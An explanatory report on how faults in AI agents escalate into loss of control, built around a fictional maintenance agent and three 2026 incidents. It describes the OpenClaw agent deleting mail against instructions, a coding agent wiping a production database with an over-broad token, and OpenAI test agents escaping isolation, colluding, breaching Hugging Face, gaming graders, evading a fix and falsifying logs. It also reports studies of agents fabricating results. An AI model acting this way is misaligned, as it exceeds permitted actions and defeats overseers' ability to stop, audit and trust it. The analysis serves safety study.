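# How single faults in AI agents lead to loss of control over tools, recovery and shutdown

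## What an AI agent is made of and what losing control of it means

An AI agent is a language model together with the software and tools it uses to act over many steps. A chatbot's user reads its text and decides what to do with it, whereas an agent sends commands to other computer systems, takes in the results and carries on, often with nobody looking at the individual steps. Bengio and colleagues (2026) write in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence on general-purpose AI, that reliability matters so much for agents because a failure can do harm before anyone can intervene.

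Many failures stay small. If a search returns nothing, the agent can try another and no harm is done. But a fault such as a lost instruction, a truncated tool result or an overly broad credential can spread from one part of the agent to another until the people responsible for it can no longer limit what it does, undo what it has done or stop it. Engineers who work on aircraft, chemical plants and large computer systems have for decades studied how faults spread, and much of the vocabulary comes from them.

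### The parts of an agent

By itself, the model can only take in text and produce text. The *harness* is ordinary software that builds the model's input at each step, reads its output and runs any tool calls in it, so the harness determines what the agent can do. The model's *context* is the text it receives at a given step, made up of the standing instructions, the task, the history of earlier steps and the results of earlier tool calls. Context size is limited, and many harnesses automatically shorten the history on long jobs. This *context compaction* can drop instructions. In the OpenClaw inbox incident, an agent deleted a user's email after compaction had dropped her instruction to wait for approval.

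*Tools* are the programs that the harness can run, such as a database query or an email client. *Credentials* are the passwords, keys and temporary tokens that other systems check before they accept a command. Together, tools and credentials determine the most damage an agent can do. A written instruction doesn't set such a limit, because it works only while it is in the context and the model follows it. A rule in the harness, or a credential that doesn't permit deletion, still applies whatever the model outputs.

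The remaining parts are for the people in charge of the agent. A *monitor* records what the agent does and flags suspicious steps, usually using both software and human reviewers. *Recovery routines* restore an earlier good state, for instance from a backup. The *shutdown path* is the full chain from someone's decision to stop the agent to the end of the agent's effects. It includes the stop button and any job that another system has already accepted and will finish later.

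Companies vary in how many of these safeguards they have in place, and outsiders can seldom check. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) used public documents to infer which safeguards a leading AI developer that uses coding agents internally might have: automated monitoring, with people reading a minority of cases in depth; human approval for commands outside a permitted list; restricted environments for at least some agents; and access controls on sensitive resources. They present these as modelling assumptions and do not claim that every developer has all of them.

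### The maintenance agent

An invented example will make the parts concrete. A travel company has a maintenance agent that looks after its booking database. The agent can query and change data, restart services, make and restore backups, and shut down a service that is failing. It makes a backup every night and keeps the latest seven, so each new one overwrites the oldest. (These numbers, and all others about the company, are illustrative.)

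An operator has only two ways to stop the agent. She can log in to a console and give a stop command, which halts the harness within seconds, or she can revoke the agent's credentials. Both depend on one identity service, the system that checks who someone is and what they may do. The console uses it to confirm the operator's identity, and revocation changes its records. The identity service also issues the agent a token, which the database accepts for one hour without a fresh check. Revocation therefore prevents the agent from getting a new token, but the old one works until it expires. The harness also lets the agent restart or shut down services, including the identity service.

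Suppose the operator asks the agent to clear out unpaid reservations. The harness puts the request into the context with the standing instructions and a description of each tool. The model's output names the query tool and gives a query for every reservation with a recorded payment. The harness reads this output, finds the tool on the permitted list, attaches the token and sends the query. The database accepts the token and runs the query. The tool returns the rows, the harness adds them to the context and the monitor writes a log entry. The model then runs again on the longer context and outputs a command to delete every reservation not in those rows.

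However, the query tool has a defect. It returns at most 500 rows and doesn't indicate when it has left some out. The company has 2,300 paid reservations, so the agent deletes 1,800 of them along with the unpaid ones.

### Fault, error and failure

In everyday speech, what went wrong here could be called a failure, an error or a fault. Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues (2004) gave these loose words fixed meanings in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, and engineers still use them. A *failure* is an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An *error* is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A *fault* is the judged or supposed cause of an error. The words "judged or supposed" let the analyst decide how far back to trace the cause, whether to the row limit or to the programmer who set it.

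Avižienis and colleagues call a fault *dormant* as long as it produces no error, which can be for years. The row limit was dormant until a query matched more than 500 rows. What happened next illustrates their account of how errors spread between parts. When a part that supplies a service fails, its failure is an external fault for the part that receives the service, and the cycle of fault, error and failure begins again there.

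| Part | Fault | Error | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query tool | Row limit with no notice | A list of 500 rows where there should be 2,300 | Delivers the short list as if it were complete |
| Model and harness | The short list | A context in which 1,800 paid reservations look unpaid | Send a command to delete them |
| Database | The deletion command | 1,800 rows missing | Shows sold seats as free |
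| Nightly backup | The damaged table | A backup without the 1,800 rows | Can restore only the damaged table |

The database and the backup routine work as designed. This is a *silent failure*, because the query tool raises no error message and every later step treats the result as good. Avižienis and colleagues call an error *latent* when it is present but undetected. All four errors in the table are latent until a customer complains or a staff member notices.

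In the same account, whether an error leads to a failure depends on the system's structure, especially any redundancy, and on whether the system ever uses the part of its state that contains the error. A harness that compared the length of the list with a row count from the database would have detected that rows were missing. If the task had needed only the ten latest payments, the missing rows would have done no harm.

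Avižienis and colleagues define a single fault as one caused by one adverse physical event or one harmful human action. They add that an external fault can do harm only where the receiving part already has a vulnerability, an internal fault that lets the external one in. So when a single fault makes an agent fail, one event triggers the failure, but it also depends on existing weaknesses, such as a harness that doesn't check counts and a database that accepts mass deletions. People who count only the trigger will tend to repair the query tool and leave those weaknesses in place.

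Faults in separate parts may also share a cause, and then safeguards that look independent fail together. The company's two stop routes have this weakness because both fail whenever the identity service fails. A monitor built on the same language model as the agent could have a milder form of it. Bengio and colleagues warn that agents that share a base model or tools may show correlated failures, and that errors can pass between agents that work together, though they say the evidence from deployed systems is limited.

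### Definitions of loss of control

The deletion of 1,800 reservations is clearly a failure. Whether it is also a loss of control depends on the definition used, and definitions differ widely.

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill put before the US Senate in September 2025, has one of the widest definitions of loss of control. According to the summary in *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), a loss-of-control scenario under the bill occurs when an AI system behaves contrary to human instruction, operates beyond its intended scope or does any of several other listed things. This definition would cover the booking accident and many ordinary software problems.

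Bengio and colleagues, by contrast, define loss of control narrowly, as one or more AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with regaining control either extremely costly or impossible. They name three conditions for this: capabilities that could undermine human control, a propensity to use those capabilities harmfully, and a deployment that gives the system the opportunity. They treat the malfunctions of present-day systems separately, under reliability. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) defends this narrow scope by arguing that catastrophic and existential events call for a different kind and urgency of response. That is a fair reason for people who plan for catastrophes, but the definition gives little help to someone who has to decide next week whether the maintenance agent may go into service.

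The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), a chapter of the code for general-purpose AI, comes closer to an engineer's question. It defines the risk as humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". This definition is about control of the model, and the European Commission says the chapter is relevant only to the small number of companies that provide the most advanced models. The definition doesn't include speed or reversal, which the chapter covers in a separate list of features that contribute to systemic risk. The travel company could therefore use a model that its provider can retrain or withdraw at will and still have no way to stop a batch of deletions.

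Carlucci and colleagues define loss of control as a state in which people can no longer reliably constrain, audit, reverse or halt the changes an AI system makes within the time required to prevent serious harm. They wrote this definition for AI developers that let agents change their own code and infrastructure, but the same four abilities and time limit can be applied to changes in a booking database.

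A definition with a time limit lends itself to testing, because someone can measure both sides of it before any accident has happened. On one side is the time people need to respond. On the other is the time until the harm becomes serious. For any means of control that is left, the company needs

time to notice + time to decide + time to carry out < time until serious harm.

Carlucci and colleagues found a 30-minute delay in the monitoring arrangements they reconstructed from published material, and questioned whether it was adequate given how fast agents act. If the travel company has the same delay and its agent deletes paid reservations at 200 a minute, the deletion is over in nine minutes and the operator hears of it 21 minutes later. By then a stop command can't save any reservations, even if it works within seconds, but the backup from the night before is intact. If the operator takes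 20 minutes to decide and the restore takes two hours, the company has its reservations back 2 hours and 50 minutes after the first deletion, except for any that customers booked that day. If serious harm begins when the first travellers are turned away, six hours after the deletion, the company has not lost control, but it would have if the restore had taken seven hours.

The example also shows that the wording is ambiguous. Strictly, people can no longer "constrain, audit, reverse or halt" the changes only if they have lost all four abilities. A looser reader might say they have lost control as soon as they lose one. The most useful reading is between these two, with control lost when the remaining abilities are not enough to prevent the serious harm in time.

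Someone still has to decide what counts as serious and when it begins, which measuring times cannot settle. A rehearsal also tests only one set of conditions, while the definition requires that people can act *reliably*, so one successful stop is weak evidence that they can. Even so, two people who disagree about the maintenance agent can at least identify which of the times they disagree about. With "extremely costly or impossible", they would first have to agree on a cost, and then on how systems more capable than any now in use would behave.

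A time-limited definition includes fairly small accidents. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) by Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, sorts events into three degrees by how severe they are and how hard they are to interrupt: deviation, bounded loss of control and strict loss of control. The wrecked booking database would be a deviation, because the damage was far below the national level at which bounded loss of control begins. Apollo Research wants policymakers to distinguish between the degrees, and anyone who calls the booking accident a loss of control should also state its scale.

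### Authority over tools, recovery and shutdown

The four abilities in Carlucci and colleagues' definition correspond to three kinds of authority that people hold over an agent. Authority here means the practical power to make something happen, so an operator who has the formal right to stop the agent but is locked out of the console has no authority over its shutdown.

Authority over tools is the power to constrain what the agent does and audit what it has done. Operators lose it when the agent's credential permits more than the task needs, when the only limit was a sentence in the agent's context and compaction has removed that sentence, or when the log omits the calls that matter.

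Authority over recovery is the power to undo what the agent has done. The travel company loses this power without any alarm. Each night after the deletion, the agent backs up the damaged table, and the seventh of these backups overwrites the last good one. Even before then, restoring an older backup discards every booking made since it was saved, so a longer delay loses more bookings.

Authority over shutdown is the power to halt. Avižienis and colleagues define a shutdown as an intentional halt of service by an authorised entity. At the travel company, the authorisation requirement is the weak point, because no system can establish that the operator is authorised when the identity service is down.

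People can lose one kind of authority and keep the others, but not always for long, because each depends on the others. If an operator restores the database while the agent is still running, the agent may delete the same rows again. If she stops the agent halfway through a change, she needs a recovery routine to clean up the part that went through. Without a trustworthy log, she cannot tell which backup is the last good one.

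None of these losses requires the model to have an aim of its own. For example, a health check might wrongly report that the identity service is failing, and an agent with permission to shut down failing services would then shut it down. The operator could no longer log in to the console or revoke the agent's credentials, while the agent's token would remain valid for up to an hour. One false reading would have removed both ways to stop the agent, even though the agent followed its instructions throughout. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) point out more generally, in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, that each AI in a system may operate exactly as its developers trained it and still lead to a hazard. Apollo Research likewise counts "pure malfunctions", which involve no misaligned goal, among the possible triggers of serious loss of control.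 The loss-of-control scenarios in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) range from accidental to intentional.

Much of the published research concerns the intentional end of that range. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) rated 19 studies of properties such as deception and self-preservation. They judged loss of control from power-seeking AI to be "weakly plausible" on the evidence so far, which is a rating of the quality of the evidence and not an estimate of probability. They accept that control can also be lost to a system that is merely unpredictable, but they did not assess that case. Their verdict therefore does not cover the travel company's problem, which is a health check.

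They still have a good reason for their focus. They argue that a system that actively resists correction is harder to recover from than one that just behaves unpredictably. After an engineer repairs one weak point, a system that sought to avoid shutdown might look for another, which a faulty health check does not do. A shutdown path that fails by accident would be unlikely to stop such a system, and even one that survives every accident anyone has thought of could fail against it.

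## Three incidents traced from the first fault to the loss of control

Real incidents are harder to trace than the maintenance agent's deletion, because outsiders rarely see the logs and most accounts come from people with a stake in the explanation. Three incidents from 2026 still left enough evidence to follow step by step. An agent deleted a Meta director's email, and she couldn't stop it from her phone. A coding agent deleted a small company's production database and its backups. Hundreds of OpenAI's test agents broke into Hugging Face's systems from an environment that OpenAI had built to keep the agents apart from each other and off the internet.

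### The OpenClaw inbox, February 2026

Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, was trying out OpenClaw, an open-source agent that ran on her Mac mini and took messages from her phone. TechBriefly reported in *OpenClaw AI agent ignores instructions wipes 200 emails for Meta director* (2026) that the agent had worked well for weeks on a low-stakes test inbox. She then connected it to her larger main inbox, asked it to suggest what to archive or delete, and told it "don't action until I tell you to". The agent deleted more than 200 emails.

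Yue said that her large inbox had triggered context compaction and that the agent had then dropped the rule against acting, according to Particle.news in *Meta AI Safety Director Says OpenClaw Agent Deleted Hundreds of Emails*. On that account, the fault was the loss of one sentence, the error was a context in which nothing forbade deletion, and the failure was the stream of delete commands. A small test inbox may never have filled the context, which would explain why the weakness stayed dormant during her trial.

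Yue's explanation is plausible, but it comes only from her. CoClaw, an unofficial site about the software, compared her story with OpenClaw's documentation and concluded that the documentation doesn't confirm that compaction caused the loss or establish how she had set up the agent. The obvious alternative is that the instruction was still in the context and the model didn't follow it. A copy of the model's input at the first deletion would show whether the instruction was still there. The agent's apology, which appears in Yue's screenshots, doesn't show this, because her complaints may have put the rule back into the context, and a model will readily apologise for breaking a rule when a user tells it that it has.

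Under either explanation, an instruction was the only thing protecting the mail from the agent. CoClaw points out that OpenClaw's documentation already described plans that wait for the user's approval before any tool runs, though nothing shows that Yue was using them. A harness that held every deletion until she approved it would have protected her mail whether the cause was compaction or disobedience. The cause still matters for designing tests, because a trial on a very full inbox would probably have exposed a compaction problem, whereas a model that sometimes disregards an instruction might do so in an inbox of any size.

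Yue noticed the deletions while they were happening. Simon Willison, a software developer, copied her 23 February post to his weblog and described her screenshot, which shows the agent's commands alternating with her messages. One command, with the comment "Nuclear option", was meant to trash everything older than 15 February that wasn't on a list of mail to keep. At 6 pm she asked the agent what it was doing. "I couldn't stop it from my phone," she wrote. Her messages went to the agent's own chat, so they could only work if the model read them and complied. She ran to the Mac mini and, as Windows Central reported in *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, killed all the processes on it.

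She could therefore shut the agent down only from one computer. She noticed the problem and decided to act quickly, so almost all the delay came from carrying out the stop, and its length depended on how far she was from the computer. If she had been on a train, she would have had no way to stop the agent. She may have kept more control over recovery, since the agent was moving mail to the trash and Gmail keeps trashed messages for a while before erasing them.

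Many outlets covered the incident, but they all drew on the same posts and screenshots, so their reports add no independent evidence. Only Yue witnessed every step. The screenshots support her account of the deletions and of the messages that failed to stop them, but they can't show what was in the model's context.

### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS sells software that car-rental companies use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. It kept its production data, the live data its customers depend on, with the cloud provider Railway. On 24 April, according to the AI Incident Database, the coding agent Cursor was working on a task in PocketOS's staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing changes. The agent, which was running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, used an access token with broad permissions to delete the storage volume that held the live database.

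The first fault was a token with much wider permissions than PocketOS had intended. *Undoable volume deletes* (2026), Railway's notice to customers, describes it as a long-lived, account-wide token that the agent found on a developer's machine. In a remark that the blog gu-log quotes in *9 Seconds to Wipe Production* (2026), PocketOS founder Jer Crane says that the company had created the token for routine work on internet domains and would never have stored it had anyone known that it could delete production volumes. The fault did no damage until an agent with a different job picked up the token.

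Railway's API, the interface through which programs send it commands, then checked that the token was valid and deleted the volume without requiring confirmation. Mahmoud Abdelwahab, writing on Railway's blog, explains that the API had always worked this way and that customers' automated scripts relied on it. A person who deleted a volume on Railway's dashboard, its web page for customers, had 48 hours to undo it. A deletion through the API took effect at once and had no undo option.

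Another Railway customer also found this out too late. In *Postgress volume lost*, a thread on Railway's support forum, the customer asks for the return of a volume deleted on 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS incident. A Railway employee replies that deletion through the API is permanent and that the 48-hour window applies only to deletions made in the dashboard.

Railway stored the backups inside the volume they were meant to protect, so one command deleted both the data and its backups. Gu-log notes that Railway's documentation mentioned this storage arrangement in one sentence. Crane reports in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that he lost the production database and all volume-level backups, and that the newest backup he could still recover was three months old.

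The deletion took nine seconds. No operator could have noticed and reacted in that time, so even a working stop button would not have helped. Only control over recovery could still have limited the harm, and PocketOS had lost that too. Thirty hours later, Railway still had not told Crane whether the data could be saved. Meanwhile, PocketOS staff rebuilt bookings from payment receipts and email logs, as Particle.news reported in *PocketOS data restored after AI agent wipe*.

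Railway restored the data. Abdelwahab writes that "the customer is back up with all their data", and Particle.news adds that Railway used off-site disaster backups. Tom's Hardware also covered the restoration in *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database*. Railway's notice of 1 May links to Abdelwahab's post, so the restoration seems to have taken a week at most. Railway has an interest in saying that the restoration was complete, but Crane could easily contradict a false claim about his own database.

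PocketOS lost control over recovery, at least from its own standpoint, even though the data was not permanently lost. The company could not restore the data itself, and for more than a day it could not find out whether anyone else could. It depended on copies that it did not manage. In the stricter sense, loss of control means that nobody could prevent serious harm in time. A car-rental firm that can't see its reservations is in trouble within hours, so whether the incident meets that definition depends on what happened at rental counters during those days.

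The agent's "confession" became the best-known part of the story. Crane, who posts on X as lifeof_jer, says the agent wrote it when asked to explain itself, and that it listed the safety rules the agent had broken. The confession is weak evidence of why the agent deleted the volume. A language model answers a question about its past actions as it answers any other, by producing text that fits the context. By then the context included the deletion, the request to explain it and presumably the rules, so a list of broken rules would fit well whatever had led to the command. The model has no record of its reasons to consult, apart from any reasoning text the harness has kept.

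Finding the cause would require running the task many times from the same starting point, changing one thing, such as the wording of the rules, and seeing how often a deletion followed. Even an accurate confession would not cover the missing undo or where Railway kept the backups. Those are the parts of the chain that people could have changed beforehand, and Railway has since changed one of them by making deletions through the API reversible for 48 hours.

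### OpenAI and Hugging Face, July 2026

Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets for other organisations. In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability. Each agent worked in its own sandbox, a closed computing environment, with no direct internet access and no approved way to communicate with the other agents.

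OpenAI had separated the agents from one another, but they all fetched software from the same internal package service. OpenAI says in its *OpenAI – Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) that many of them also used the same credential for it by design. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, sent two staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research into OpenAI to study the agents' behaviour. METR notes in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that the service doesn't isolate the activity of its different users. Each agent could therefore leave traces there for the others. This was the first fault, and it was in the design of the test environment before any agent had misbehaved.

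| Date (2026) | Event | Who attests it |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent in training, stuck without a file, leaves a request for it on the package service; others soon find such notes and add their own | OpenAI |
| About 26 May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using this message board, and agents reaching the internet against the rules | OpenAI |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert; on-call staff trace it to ExploitGym and advise that the run need not stop | OpenAI |
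| 4–6 July | The agents' traffic knocks out the service; staff find that agents have gained administrator access, rebuild it and stop giving new runs the shared credential | OpenAI |
| 7–8 July | Testing resumes; within about a day agents reach the internet and set up new message boards | OpenAI and METR |
| 11–13 July | About 700 agents take part in the intrusion into Hugging Face | METR for the number |
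| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion without knowing who is behind it | Hugging Face |
| 19 July | An alert at 12:03 UTC leads staff to begin stopping the runs at 17:37 | OpenAI |
| 29 July | OpenAI shuts down the last known version of the model family | OpenAI |

The fault was triggered by another in the test itself, where some ExploitGym tasks have no solution by the permitted route. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that these made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the message board. Agents with nothing left to try began to search their surroundings. Repairing the tasks would have removed this trigger, but an agent that searched for any other reason would have found the same shared service.

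The problem then spread through the agents' messages. METR counted roughly 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages and files on the main board between 8 and 13 July. One agent found Hugging Face users' credentials exposed on the internet and posted them, and hundreds of others could then build on that discovery. When the attack began, 533 agents had been on the board for some hours, and over 90% of them joined in. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained for persistence, among other things. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also offers to the public.

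The two investigations differ somewhat on what the agents were looking for. OpenAI says they were searching for solutions to the tasks. METR, which read the agents' reasoning text, concluded that they mostly wanted clues about how the test was scored. The agents expected a check on whether they had reached their answers by the permitted route and spent enormous effort on ways to fool it, but OpenAI had never built one.

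In either case, this was more than a malfunction like a faulty health check shutting down the identity service. According to METR, agents recognised in their reasoning that the attack was out of scope and joined it anyway. Agents also got around the repair of 6 July in less than two days. Uuk and colleagues worry about systems that respond to correction by finding another way. These agents were pursuing a test score, not their own survival, but the engineers faced much the same difficulty.

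OpenAI had several chances to discover that the agents weren't isolated. On 27 June its monitoring worked and responders identified the message board, but OpenAI decided to let the run continue. After the outage of 4 July, staff treated the incident as a security hole in the package service and closed that hole. OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for detection and response did not yet see the significance of agents communicating. Axios, in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), says that OpenAI missed and failed to act on several warnings. OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response. The on-call staff deserve some sympathy, because they were watching a test in which agents are supposed to attack software, and suspicious activity is hard to tell from the exercise itself.

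OpenAI's monitoring was far too slow for the July attack. Agents went from running commands on one Hugging Face machine to administrator-level access across several groups of machines in under 13 hours. OpenAI's alert came on 19 July, eight days after the first disclosure of Hugging Face's internal data and six days after the intrusion had ended. The monitoring tool had detected agents starting to break into OpenAI's own research infrastructure, activity that OpenAI says played no part in the Hugging Face attack. Without that activity, the alert might have come even later.

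OpenAI now runs a monitor that reads agents' reasoning text, and the company claims that this monitor would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. An alert that early could have prevented the breach, provided that the team stopped the run this time. But OpenAI made this claim about its own system after it knew what to look for, and its agreement with METR excluded the effectiveness of safeguards from METR's investigation.

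Hugging Face, not OpenAI, ended the intrusion. *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how Hugging Face's own detection system flagged the compromise, after which the company closed the way in, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. It was also helped when a large share of the agents stopped at once at about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, including all eleven that METR had identified as the main coordinators. METR thinks an external process killed them but doesn't know which one. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July. Cancelling the credentials could not reverse the theft of private data the agents had already copied.

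OpenAI discovered its own part in this almost by chance on 20 July, when staff investigating the alert found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. They contacted Hugging Face so that it could cancel the credentials, but it had already replaced two of them during its own response, a detail Willison highlights in his chronology, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026). By 23 July staff had reported that all work with the model family was shut down, but they then found one more version. Although OpenAI owned the models and controlled the machines, it did not shut down this last version until 29 July, ten days after the alert.

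OpenAI lost containment, which is authority over tools on a large scale. It could no longer limit what the agents reached, and for weeks it didn't know this. Nothing suggests that a stop order on 27 June would have failed, but nobody gave one.

Most of what the public knows about events inside OpenAI comes from OpenAI, and METR's work is a partial check on the company's account. METR's three investigators spent six days on site and received about 1,300 transcripts. They agreed the questions with OpenAI, but OpenAI alone set the dates and could remove non-public information from the published text. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. The investigators had far too much material to read themselves, so they left much of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. METR says these agents made mistakes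 and that it can't rule out deception. The totals are therefore good estimates, but summaries of what particular agents were thinking deserve more caution.

OpenAI and METR appear to disagree about whether agents falsified the logs used to monitor them. OpenAI writes that none of the attempts it observed to falsify records of tool use affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. METR found falsified tool calls in at least 96 of the transcripts OpenAI gave it, all of them apparently small trials. The two may be describing different logs. But if METR's transcripts match what a monitor would read, the agents had also begun to damage people's ability to audit them. The best independent evidence concerns the intrusion, which Hugging Face reconstructed from more than 17,000 recorded events. Hugging Face published its first findings before it had any idea that OpenAI was involved.

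### What the three chains share

| | OpenClaw inbox | PocketOS | OpenAI and Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|---|
| First fault | Instruction to wait apparently dropped in compaction | Token far broader than its purpose | Package service shared by agents that were meant to be isolated |
| How it spread | The model issued delete commands and the harness ran them | The API accepted the token; the deleted volume also held the backups | Agents passed on discoveries and credentials, and others acted on them |
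| Barrier absent or failed | Approval enforced by the harness | Narrow token, delay before deletion, separate backups | Separation between agents; a decision to stop after the June alert |
| Authority lost | Shutdown, except at the machine | Tools and recovery | Tools (containment) |
| How people regained control | Yue killed the processes at the computer | Railway restored the data from off-site copies | Hugging Face cut the agents off; OpenAI later shut them down |
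| Who attests the chain | Yue, in posts and screenshots | Crane and Railway, who agree on the token and the deletion | OpenAI, METR and Hugging Face, each for a part |

In all three cases people relied on a separation that didn't exist. Yue's stop messages passed through the agent they were supposed to stop, PocketOS's backups were stored in the volume they were supposed to replace, and OpenAI's sandboxes were connected through the package service. Each of these shared parts was a common cause of failure, like the identity service that both of the travel company's stop routes depend on. Someone could have found each one beforehand by asking what else would stop working if a given part failed, which didn't require any insight into the model.

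In each incident, people regained control through something the fault hadn't reached: a keyboard, off-site copies, or another company's security team. Only the keyboard belonged to the person running the agent. PocketOS and OpenAI depended on outsiders for the most important step, and neither had arranged that help in advance.

These three incidents don't give a failure rate. They became public because something went badly and conspicuously wrong, and nobody has published how many inboxes, databases and test runs agents handled without trouble over the same months. Faults that a working barrier caught, or that nobody noticed, are also missing from the public record. To estimate how often a broken tool or a missing instruction leads an agent to do harm, researchers have to reproduce the same fault many times under controlled conditions and count the harmful outcomes.

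## What agents do when a tool or a component fails

Engineers often cause a fault on purpose in a test system to learn how the system responds and how far the fault spreads. This method, called *fault injection*, is decades old, and in late 2026 several research groups applied it to AI agents.

*When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) reports the most detailed of these experiments. The test system has real files, small databases, a local web server and a restricted command line. The shortest of the 30 tasks needs two tool calls, and the longest needs at least seven. Every task has a known correct answer and a second way to reach it, so an agent that loses one tool can still succeed.

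The study injected nine types of fault. After a timeout, a network error or a locked database, a repeated call has a 50% chance of working. The other six faults recur on every attempt: a denied permission, a login requirement, a missing file, garbled output, an incomplete result and a script that exits with an error. Four models ran each task three times under every fault that applied to it, for a total of 2,100 runs with a fault. Another model then compared each final answer with the correct one. A run counted as a *fabrication* if the agent asserted a wrong or unsupported value, and as an *honest failure* if it reported that the data was unavailable or gave no result.

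| Model | Correct | Honest failure | Fabrication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 18.9% | 55.2% | 25.9% |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion parameters | 33.0% | 48.4% | 18.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 62.9% | 18.1% | 19.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 67.6% | 26.9% | 5.5% |
| All four | 45.6% | 37.1% | 17.3% |

One of the fabrications closely resembles the maintenance agent's accident. A file read returned only half the rows of a sales table, and the agent reported a total revenue "across all rows" of 32,000 dollars when the correct figure was 48,750. Anyone who received that report would have had no reason to doubt it. If the agent had reported the failure instead, the next person or program would have known that something was missing.

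Success rates alone don't show this difference. Claude Haiku recovered almost as often as DeepSeek, but about half of its failures were fabrications, compared with about one in six of DeepSeek's. Comparisons between faults are safer than the absolute figures. Kaynar and colleagues also ran every task without a fault but don't report a success rate for those runs, so it isn't clear how many of the smallest model's failures were due to the faults.

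### Incomplete results and silent ingestion

| Fault | Correct | Honest failure | Fabrication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete result | 39.5% | 22.2% | 38.3% |
| Garbled output | 55.6% | 28.1% | 16.4% |
| Permission denied | 6.6% | 78.1% | 15.3% |
| Timeout | 60.0% | 25.3% | 14.7% |
| Network error | 58.3% | 27.8% | 13.9% |
| Login required | 33.3% | 53.4% | 13.2% |
| Script exits with an error | 55.6% | 33.3% | 11.1% |
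| Not found | 58.6% | 30.3% | 11.1% |
| Database locked | 55.3% | 38.6% | 6.1% |

Agents almost always failed the task when they were denied a permission, but they usually admitted it. When they received an incomplete result, they failed less often but fabricated two and a half times as often. Incomplete results led to fabrication more often than any other fault for every model, and even DeepSeek fabricated in 27.2% of those runs. The true rate may be higher, because in 84 of the 307 runs where this fault fired there was nothing to cut from the result, for example because it had only one row.

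Kaynar and colleagues conclude that the type of fault matters more than the model. Fault type explains 6.1% of the variation in whether a run ends in a fabrication, and the model explains 3.8%. Most of the variation is therefore due to something else, perhaps the task or chance.

They call the mechanism *silent ingestion*. The agent accepts faulty data as valid when it first arrives, without repeating the call or flagging a problem, and bases its answer on that data. In Avižienis and colleagues' terms, the tool's silent failure becomes a latent error in the context.

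Under recurring faults, agents that repeated a visibly failing call at most once fabricated in 20.7% of runs, while those that repeated it three or more times fabricated in 7.0%. These figures don't support the rival explanation that agents fabricate under pressure after a string of failed attempts. The comparison is weaker than it looks, though, because an incomplete result never fails visibly, so runs with incomplete results tend to fall into the low-retry group.

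A second experiment gives better evidence that the content of a tool's reply affects whether agents fabricate. Kaynar and colleagues varied only the reply, keeping the task, the tool and the moment of the fault the same. Agents fabricated in 35.2% of runs after a misleading partial result, 19.8% after a valid but empty one and 16.0% after an explicit denial. All four models fabricated more after the partial result than after the denial, but the size of the difference varied. DeepSeek's rates were 25% and zero, while those of the smallest Llama, the weakest model, were 37% and 33%, so telling it plainly that the data was unavailable made little difference.

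*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) measured whether agents notice bad data separately from whether they use it. The experiment used 24 tasks from a public test of tool use, six models from three families and one fault per run. Three of the four types of fault produced an explicit error: a timeout, a missing tool and a renamed parameter. The fourth returned a wrong value in the right format, such as a number shifted by 20 to 60% or a list with one item missing. A language model then judged from the agent's next message whether the agent had treated the result as a problem.

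Agents reported a problem in 91.3% of runs with an explicit error and 58.8% of runs with a quietly wrong value. The baseline for both figures is 26.8%, the share of runs in which agents reported a problem although the call had worked. Agents detected the three explicit errors at nearly identical rates, although these errors call for quite different responses. Kraishan infers that agents respond much more to the error message than to what the tool has returned. The judge's labels matched a human's in 86% of a sample, which is good enough for a gap of 32 points.

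The maintenance agent's query tool, which returns at most 500 rows in this illustration, produces this quiet type of fault. A person or an agent might find a total of exactly 500 suspicious, but in Kaynar and colleagues' runs with incomplete or garbled data, the agent repeated the call at most once 91% of the time. A designer should assume that the agent will accept the incomplete list.

### What agents do after they notice

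In Kraishan's experiment, noticing a fault did little to help agents recover. Agents that treated the result as a problem recovered in 55.6% of runs, compared with 55.7% for agents that didn't. These raw rates understate any benefit of noticing, because the quiet fault was both the hardest to notice and one of the easier ones to recover from. With the type of fault held constant, the odds of recovery were about 1.5 times higher for agents that noticed. With the model also held constant, they were 1.3 times higher, a difference that could be due to chance.

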